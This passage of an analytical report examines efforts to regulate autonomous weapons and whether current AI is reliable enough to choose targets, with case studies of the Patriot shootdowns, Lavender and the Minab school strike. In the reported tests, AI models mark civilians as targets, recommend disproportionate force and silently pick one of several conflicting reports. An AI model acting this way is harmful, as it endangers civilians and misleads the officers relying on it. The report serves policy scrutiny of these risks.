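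Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The headline from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than JURIST's account, in which the count includes states that are merely "open to" negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections.

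The United States already has a voluntary agreement to offer other countries, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the declaration in 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by November 2024. They commit to testing their systems, reviewing them for legality and being able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The American government treats the declaration as an extension of Directive 3000.09 to other countries. The declaration can spread good practices among allies that already want them, but it bans no weapons and is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

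### Slow talks and absent powers

Treaty-making is slow. Russia's V2U appeared eleven years after the Geneva talks began, and under the new schedule those talks will continue for at least two more years. The delay comes more from the veto than from the subject, so Løvold expects the states that want a treaty to pursue one elsewhere. Groups of willing states have done this before, leaving the usual forums to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

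The United States, Russia and China, however, joined neither of those treaties. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia could use against them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would put any member with a dangerous neighbour under the same pressure to leave. Without the major powers, it could still shape what most countries buy and what exporters can sell them, but it would do little to limit the use of these weapons in a war between the countries that lead in the technology.

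No other country can veto a national law. The Senate committee approved its rules within days of Reed and Coons introducing their bill, although the act still needed months of negotiation. But a country that acts alone has to accept limits that its rivals may not share, so its legislators will probably choose rules that barely hinder its forces in combat. They could require records, realistic tests and incident reports, since a force that knows when its weapons fail also fights better. Schiff's rule on lost communications would hinder forces more.

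### Disputed definitions

The effect of a ban depends heavily on how it defines the weapon. In 2018 China proposed to the expert group a definition covering only weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would require China to give up almost nothing.

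A single word in a definition can also change which weapons a law covers. The UN guidance that JURIST cites describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select *and* engage targets without human intervention. Schiff's bill covers a weapon that can identify, select *or* engage them. With "and", a state might argue that its drone falls outside the rules because a person identifies the targets before the software selects among them. With "or", a missile that only identifies a tank for its operator might count as autonomous, although the same bill lists identification among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons.

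Legislators can partly avoid this problem by basing duties on what a weapon does. For example, a rule requiring records for any weapon that uses AI to choose or recommend targets applies wherever the disputed line is drawn. Congress can also correct a poor definition in the next year's defence act, while treaty members would have to reopen negotiations.

### The difficulty of verifying software

Even a well-drafted treaty needs a way to detect cheating. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement compared against an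 objective standard.

Nobody has an equivalent detector for autonomy. Two drones may have the same camera, computer and explosive, and differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval. An inspector could examine the code, but the owner could replace it the next day. Few armed forces would show an adversary the code, because it would reveal how to deceive the weapon. Methods for working out what a neural network has learned are not yet reliable enough to settle disputes between experts, let alone governments.

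Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits. That would be modest progress, and a state could still share only what suited it.

A treaty can have some value without inspections. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have not made such lasers a common weapon. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. States seem likely to obey an unverified ban when they do not much want the weapon, and many states want autonomous weapons. Some limits would be easier to check than others. After an attack, investigators can often establish whether a drone struck people or a radar, but proving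 that no human chose the target is much harder.

Compliance with a national statute is much easier to verify than compliance with a treaty. Congress can require the armed forces to keep records and give auditors with security clearances access to them, without Russian inspectors having to look at American code. Officials may still hide things from Congress, but they risk their careers by doing so, and colleagues may report them.

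### What a statute adds

A statute can cover every weapon the armed forces use, including those that run on the military's own models, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers. If the law requires human supervision from every company, a company that insists on it also does not lose the sale to a less cautious rival.

A statute is much harder to undo than an internal directive. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Repeal would need a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Congress could also forbid spending on a type of weapon until the test office certifies it, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend funds that Congress has not provided.

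Congress could also settle part of the Anthropic dispute. The D.C. Circuit split over whether a supplier "manipulates" its product by openly restricting it. Congress could add a sentence to the 2018 Act to exclude restrictions that a company discloses before the sale. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could not use the Act to treat those restrictions as a security threat.

Enforcement would remain difficult. American courts rarely review military operations, and foreign civilians injured by a weapon have little chance of suing over a breach. A president may also claim that a rule about weapons in battle interferes with his powers as commander in chief. Much of the enforcement would therefore fall to congressional committees, which may be reluctant to embarrass a president of their own party.

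A carelessly drafted law could also return control to the Pentagon. The Senate committee's framework requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", among other things, and the department can change its policy at any time. Schiff's bill avoids this for the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles on AI by requiring weapons to follow the version in force on 1 January 2025. The Secretary of War would have to publish any revision to the principles at least 30 days before it took effect.

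## Whether today's AI is reliable enough to choose targets unsupervised

Amodei claimed that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he gave no figures. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 provide rough ones. They support his claim for weapons that search for vehicles among civilian traffic, but not for every weapon that selects its own targets, because some operate in places where there is almost nothing else to hit.

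### How targeting software fails

A recognition network identifies a tank by visual patterns learned from its training images. On a battlefield that looks different from those images, a tank may lack the patterns, or something harmless may share them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on the same task using 289 images of military vehicles taken from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, a difference the researchers attributed to video quality. A commander who had seen only the results from the third video would have expected about twice the accuracy that the model achieved on the second.

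Choosing a better model does not reliably prevent accuracy from falling in unfamiliar settings. Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, used 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian datasets and found that a change of setting affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, the detectors ranked differently on unfamiliar ground, and larger versions were not consistently more robust. In an extreme case from *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector's overlap score, which is 1 when it outlines every target perfectly, fell from 0.608 on a standard dataset to 0.001 on satellite images of tiny ships.

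Bad weather can also reduce accuracy. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) added artificial snow, rain or solid bars to images of 18 types of military vehicle, covering a growing share of each image. With about 80% of the image covered, bars lowered one strong model's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, while rain lowered it by 60.2. Bars leave whole parts of a vehicle visible, such as a turret or a row of wheels, but rain breaks up every part. Artificial rain only roughly approximates a real storm, so the exact figures may not hold in the field.

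An enemy will also create bad conditions on purpose. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations. Other armies will presumably follow, so weapon designers have to assume that some tanks in view will be fakes.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested AI models by having them write guidance software for a simulated attack drone and revise it between launches. A box in the first camera frame marked the vehicle to hit. Software written by Claude Opus 5, the best-performing model, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. The rate fell to 8% when the car's colour blended with its surroundings, and no model's software consistently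 handled camouflage, evasive driving or decoys.

The simulated camera was cruder than many real ones, and some drones in service carry a separate module for tracking the target. But the software started the test with a target already selected and only had to keep track of it. A weapon that selects its own targets must first find the right vehicle.

Recognition errors are especially dangerous when the network's confidence score is high. The score reflects only how closely an image matches what the network learned, and a bus under a tarpaulin may closely match "armoured vehicle". Requiring a minimum score before a weapon fires therefore screens out only the low-confidence errors.

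General-purpose models also make worse combat decisions when information is missing. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 136 combat scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and scored their decisions from 0 to 1 on the choice of targets, the forces used, the timing and the protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.84 with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the sentences from the scenarios, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%.

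Contradictory reports did more harm than missing ones. The same model scored 0.48 when it received conflicting versions of 40% of the tactical details. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the others, or just compare troop numbers. They rarely asked for clarification or became more cautious. A staff officer who reads the resulting plan may see no sign that some of the intelligence contradicted it.

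A weapon can identify a building correctly and still hit the wrong place because its navigation or target list is wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes flawed intelligence databases behind AI-proposed targets in Iran and an overlooked note that one site was a school. In Anthropic's simulation, when jamming cut off satellite navigation, the best model's software brought only about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination. Armed drones in a swarm can also lose contact with one another, and Wood and colleagues point out that designers must decide what each drone does when that happens.

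Fitting a language model onto the small computer inside a weapon can make the model less reliable. Engineers compress the model by storing its internal numbers with less precision. Li and colleagues measured how often small models respected the law of war in their scenarios, and compression cut the rate for one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, from 31.0% to 7.5%. A good test result for the full model therefore gives little assurance about the compressed copy that the weapon would run.

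### What researchers have measured

The highest published accuracy is 98%, for identifying fine details of military vehicles in radar images. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, for a model that combines vision and language. But they trained and tested the model on images from the same public collection, which makes the task easier, and the drop in accuracy between videos from Ukraine suggests by how much.

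The largest model that van Woerden and colleagues tested correctly identified which of 18 vehicle types was shown in 88.5% of clear photographs, without any special training on those types. Most of the photographs came from public sources, where vehicles tend to be large and centered in the frame.

Detection is harder, because the software must find the object before it can label it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detector on footage that could not have been in any public model's training data. Research partners had recorded it at military sites in France and Norway, where snow, rain and trees obstructed the view. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best one scored 29.3% out of a possible 100% on average precision,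 which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. On small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

Those scores understate the software's ability. The measure penalises a detector for leaving the gun barrel out of the box it draws around a tank, which hardly matters to a soldier who wants to know whether a tank is there. More importantly, the detectors had learned from civilian pictures. A weapons maker with a large military collection should do better, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military pictures is still essential. Extra training on civilian drone footage was a poor substitute, raising one detector's score from 17.5% to 27.1% on pictures from the air but cutting it from 26.9% to 18.9% on pictures from the ground.

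WARBENCH tested the legal judgment of general-purpose models. When a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful recommendations 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Claude's rate rose to 94.5% when Li and colleagues had it reason explicitly before deciding. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19%. The models also made better tactical decisions in open country than in towns, where most civilians would be.

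The gaps between the leading models are too small to mean much. Three of the language models under test also did the grading, using checklists written by military lawyers. In a trial on 27 scenarios, models using these checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time on average. The gap between the large and small models is far too wide for grading errors to explain. The three small models, which can run on a laptop, complied only 31.0% to 38.5% of the time. Their performance matters for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model running in a data centre.

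Most drones in service do not use language models. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine deploys task-specific networks about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. A chatbot's poor legal judgment is therefore not evidence that such a network will mistake a tractor for a tank, but it is a reason not to let the chatbot direct the network.

When researchers asked current general-purpose models to find targets in drone and satellite images, the models often marked civilians, according to Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). The test covered 14 models from eight developers but did not assess real-world targeting accuracy, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), so it does not provide an error rate for a weapon.

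Older results are mostly out of date. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* (2024) reported that US forces were using Project Maven's image recognition to find targets in the Red Sea, but accuracy scores from the project's early years are for networks that engineers have had years to replace. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises and found that all three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Their developers have since released much stronger models.

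The public evidence covers vehicle recognition in photographs, video and radar images; pursuit of a target that someone has already marked; and decisions in written scenarios. It does not include a large trial in which a weapon in service finds, identifies and attacks targets while a capable opponent tries to fool it. Manufacturers and armed forces may have such results, and classified systems may perform better than a civilian detector does in snow, but outsiders cannot rely on results they have not seen.

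### Why most flagged targets can be false

Accuracy figures can mislead even when they are correct, because real targets are often rare. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles in a district, of which 100 are military. Its software detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones, so it flags 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian vehicles. Only about a third of the flagged vehicles are military, even though the software classifies 98% of all the vehicles correctly.

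If a person then checks each flagged vehicle and rejects 90% of the false targets, along with 5% of the real ones by mistake, about 90 real targets and 20 false ones remain. The share of real targets therefore rises to about 82%.

| Case | Real targets left | False targets left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, 100 of 10,000 vehicles military | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| The same, after human review | about 90 | about 20 | 82% |
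| Software alone, 5,000 of 10,000 vehicles military | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

Human review removes nearly 180 false targets here, but also about five real ones. The benefit depends on the reviewer examining the picture properly. A reviewer who trusts the software and approves nearly everything would leave the share close to a third. The benefit also depends on the reviewer not making the same mistakes as the software, which is hard to guarantee if both have only the same blurred image.

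In the last row of the table, the software is the same as in the first, but half the vehicles are military, as they might be on a road just behind the front, so nearly all the flagged vehicles are real targets. A manufacturer who quotes a single accuracy figure therefore tells the buyer very little about how many civilians the weapon will attack. The buyer also needs the false alarm rate and an estimate of how many civilian vehicles will be in the area.

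Without a reviewer in the first district, the software could wrongly flag no more than five of the 9,900 civilian vehicles if 95% of its targets were to be real. That is about 1 in 2,000, one-fortieth of the 2% error rate in the example. Five civilian vehicles would still be on the list, and whether an attack based on that list was lawful would depend on what else the commander could have done to check the vehicles.

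### How many trials it takes to know

Showing that a weapon fails very rarely takes a lot of testing. If trials are independent and the weapon has the same chance *p* of failing in each one, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all only 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3,000 trials, all of which the weapon must pass. If it fails once, the total rises to about 4,700. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

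In the example district, showing that a system meets the standard of 1 false alarm in 2,000 civilian vehicles would take about 6,000 civilian vehicles in a row with no false alarm. A drone can film that many cars in an afternoon, but the trials have to be independent, and a hundred frames of the same car in the same light are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The footage that Liezenga and colleagues used has 3,316 frames, which would be enough for the 1 in 1,000 standard if each frame were an independent trial, but the frames come from 80 videos recorded at two sites.

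The trials must also take place in conditions like those where the weapon will be used. Successful trials in a Norwegian forest, however many, can't establish how often the weapon would fail in an Iraqi town. Engineers can often list the ways conventional software might fail and check each one, but Alblas and colleagues explain that this is not feasible for vision software because the range of possible images is practically unlimited. Testers can check only a sample of those images, and an opponent will look for cases they missed.

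A model may need to go through the trials again after it is changed. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the final layer of one recognition model on a small set of military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. But the share of that accuracy it kept under artificial snow, averaged over light to total cover, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, so its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%. A tester who looked only at clear pictures would have approved the retrained model without knowing that it was barely better in snow.

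Testers do not always have to repeat every test after a system changes. A new battery controller should not affect target recognition, and engineers can run a new model on thousands of recorded images within hours. Recorded images are useful for catching abilities that an update has damaged, but they are weaker evidence of a low failure rate, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes on the same images end up fitting it to them. Completing 3,000 fresh trials within Hegseth's 30-day goal would require 100 a day. A simulator can run that many, but only under the conditions its makers thought to include.

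### Where machines already do well

None of this rules out autonomous weapons in narrow settings. An object approaching a warship at the speed of a missile is almost always a missile, so the Phalanx gun works under conditions like those in the last row of the table, or better. The Harpy, which attacks military radars, has a similar advantage because few civilians operate them. The designers of both weapons chose targets with a distinctive signature, so neither weapon has to interpret a scene as complex as a street.

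In a newer example of the same pattern, a NATO-backed Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it in 2026, but it relied on a map that people had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). People therefore still made part of the judgment. The demonstration is also very weak evidence of reliability because, by the arithmetic above, a single success rules out only failure rates of more than 95%.

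According to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026), Iranian forces have benefited from software that takes minutes instead of hours to label equipment at American bases in commercial satellite images. Image recognition can evidently be good enough to be useful in war. But the locations of those bases are well known, nearly everything inside them is military, and people still use the labels to refine the choice of targets.

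A harder objection to Amodei's position is that people make mistakes too. A weapon that wrongly attacks one vehicle in fifty might still be an improvement on frightened soldiers at a checkpoint. The tests of military vehicle recognition described here did not include people, so they cannot show whether AI makes fewer mistakes. A rough comparison exists for a different skill, working out where a photograph was taken. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres across 6,000 pictures, against 151 kilometres for the top 0.01% of players of a geography game, who worked from a different set of pictures. Although the model's performance was superhuman, it placed fewer than a quarter of its pictures within one kilometre of the correct location, which is far too inaccurate for aiming a weapon.

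Even a machine that made fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers on average could repeat the same mistake across many weapons at once. Ramos's mistaken order in Afghanistan affected one platoon, but a thousand drones running the same software may all mistake the same model of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher within the same hour. An average error rate does not capture that risk, which is a reason to limit how many weapons run a new version of the software until it has a track record.

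AI models are improving quickly, so today's scores may not be permanent. On clear pictures of the 18 types of military vehicle, a 2021 OpenAI model was 34.8% accurate, while the best newer model reached 88.5%. The newer model was about twelve times larger, and it lost a smaller share of its accuracy when the researchers covered part of the picture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe pictures, using two sets of pictures. The older models made significantly more detection errors on one set than on the other, but the newer ones found the relevant objects accurately in most cases.

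As AI gets better at recognizing everyday scenes, it will probably get better at recognizing military ones too, at least in part. This will help less against decoys, because the enemy will also improve those. Gupta and Reddie propose live, adversarial benchmarks that keep measuring what AI systems can do as weapons. They had export controls and disclosure rules in mind, but the benchmarks would also suit a limit on autonomous targeting. The limit could then be lifted in one setting at a time, for example on the open sea before in cities, as models pass tests that an opponent has had a chance to make harder.

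## What weak safeguards do to civilians and to friendly forces

Laboratory tests measure how often software misidentifies a target, but not how well the people and rules meant to catch the mistake do so before a weapon fires. Evidence on that comes from wars, and the best-documented case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and the American and British governments both investigated.

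### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. The batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the official American inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but they had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft.

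On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent a coded radio query and got no answer. The Tornado was 25 kilometres away, and the crew was watching up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal. They had about a minute to judge the software's classification and decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

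The software worked as programmed. Its programmers had based the profile on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made it very broad. The British investigators thought it should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft's path was about to change. But the US Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training did not focus on identifying false alarms.

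Several other safeguards might have saved the aircraft. The table shows what went wrong with each and how officials responded. The ban on fully automatic firing and the advice to pilots come from Trench Art's *a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery*, a newsletter account of the incidents.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply | It sent none, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display | The commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure |
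| A simpler, unencrypted IFF code | The battery had not loaded the codes | Commanders told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery | The Defense Science Board asked for better sharing of information between air defence systems |
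| Routes for returning aircraft | The procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriots | The board asked for safe return corridors |
| The crew's judgement | The crew had little information against which to check the symbol | Commanders barred fully automatic firing, and the board asked for more operator control |

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation blamed the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among the causes. The two findings are compatible because a person made the final decision, as the rules required, but the rules and the system's design left that person very little chance of deciding correctly.

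In early April another Patriot battery classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the board examined. Two mistaken shootdowns are about one per 20,000 sorties, an error rate that would be excellent in a laboratory test. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets, or nearly a fifth. The share was this high because real targets were rare, and the same rarity can fill a drone's target list with civilian vehicles.

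The board also found that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The military therefore went to war with a safeguard it knew was weak. The board proposed giving operators more control, but it accepted that largely automatic operation would be necessary against heavy missile attacks, when people cannot keep up.

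### Over-trust in machine advice

The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the software, but people can trust a machine too much without such training. This tendency, called automation bias, takes two forms. People may follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it acted on the missile symbol, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not warn them about it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested the first form in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture without its mark and decided whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases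 in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67% of cases in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy fell substantially because many of their original answers had been right.

The task was deliberately difficult and the volunteers were not soldiers in a command post, so the percentages won't apply directly to military targeting. Deferring to a machine is also sensible when it is usually right, but the volunteers could not tell how good this one was. An analyst using targeting software has the same problem if nobody has measured its error rate for the kind of target on the screen.

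### AI-proposed targets in Gaza

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) notes that Israel has used Gospel, Lavender and similar systems for years. How much their recommendations determined Israel's actions in Gaza is disputed.

The most detailed allegations come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the software was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham's sources also said that, early in the war, the army accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

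The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said that its analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected collateral damage for every strike.

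In both accounts, a person approved each attack, but the accounts differ on whether that person exercised any judgement. If Abraham's sources are right, officers went ahead knowing that roughly one name in ten was wrong, which over 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people. The fault would then lie mainly in the human check and the rules, not in an unexpected software failure. Attacks under the rule on acceptable civilian deaths would have killed bystanders even if every name on the list had been correct. If the military is right, Lavender had a much smaller part in choosing whom to kill. Tracing a particular death to a wrong score would require Israeli records that are not public.

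### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

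The error began with outdated targeting data. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separated the two by 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

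Human reviewers then had several chances to find the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the base was probably on a target list that Central Command had built over decades, and that people would normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

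DoD had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The investigation was based on officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Nobody responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack.

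Whether AI contributed is harder to settle. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, alongside the old data and the shortage of time, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). These accounts may be compatible. There is no evidence that a model picked out the school, which had been in the database as a military site for years. But Maven Smart System had reduced the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. If they did expect this, their reliance on it was the second form of automation bias, in which people assume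 nothing is wrong because a machine has given no warning.

CNN's sources say people bypassed warnings in the military's target-development software, while Bloomberg's say software failed to warn its users. Both could be true if the accounts concern different programs or different kinds of problem. If only one is true, it matters which, because better software would not help an officer who ignores its warnings. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

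American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target at that pace. But Minab was a fixed site that planners could have checked in advance. Spending half an hour re-examining each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about one working day for 63 analysts. That is a modest amount of labour for a military that could afford the missiles, so if there was too little time to check the site, it was because commanders chose to move that fast.

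The published evidence therefore suggests that the fault lay mainly in the data, the human check and the priorities that weakened that check, though AI may have contributed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to meet the duty of precautions, which applies no matter how a site got onto a list.

Central Command and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now re-examine old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the master database, so an analyst's discovery may again fail to reach the people who need it.

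Investigators sent the inquiry's findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that DoD intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. DoD had not released the findings by 26 November. Until it does, other units and allied forces cannot learn from them as the British and Americans learned from the Tornado.

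### Autonomous final guidance in Ukraine

Drones that finish an attack on their own after losing their radio link have become an important weapon in Ukraine, but evidence about their mistakes is limited. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets and that the risk of collateral damage is too high. This is one manufacturer's view, though manufacturers usually have a commercial incentive to praise the technology.

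Kateryna Bondar of CSIS gave a more favourable figure in 2025, estimating that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But her figure is about reaching an object that a pilot has usually already chosen, while the developer's claim is about finding one. A drone that hits its target may also have been aimed at the wrong vehicle.

Nobody has published an inquiry like the Patriot ones into a drone that switched to the wrong target after jamming began. Such an inquiry would be difficult because the jammed drone sends back no video and destroys its own computer when it explodes. A family whose car is hit may never learn whether the pilot chose it or the tracker switched to it from a military truck. The public record therefore doesn't establish a fault in the software, the data or the human check, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence of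 how often the software fails.

Human pilots caused the best-documented harm from small drones in Ukraine. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in Kherson province by attacking civilians with drones. The operators could watch their victims through the camera. The fault lay with the operators and whoever directed them, and better image recognition would not have corrected it.

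### The case that autonomy saves lives

People who think autonomous weapons could make war less deadly for civilians start from human error and cruelty. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information where a soldier would shoot. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in what it believed was self-defence. The owner of an uncrewed weapon could program it to keep tracking for a few more seconds, even at the risk of losing the weapon.

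There is some evidence that automation has benefits. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley credited AI with cutting the time needed to send threat intelligence to American cockpits in the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This gives crews more time to fly around a missile battery.

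People also make fatal errors when a machine's information is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer showed the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software that acted on its own data might not have fired, although software can also misidentify friendly aircraft, as it did with the Tornado.

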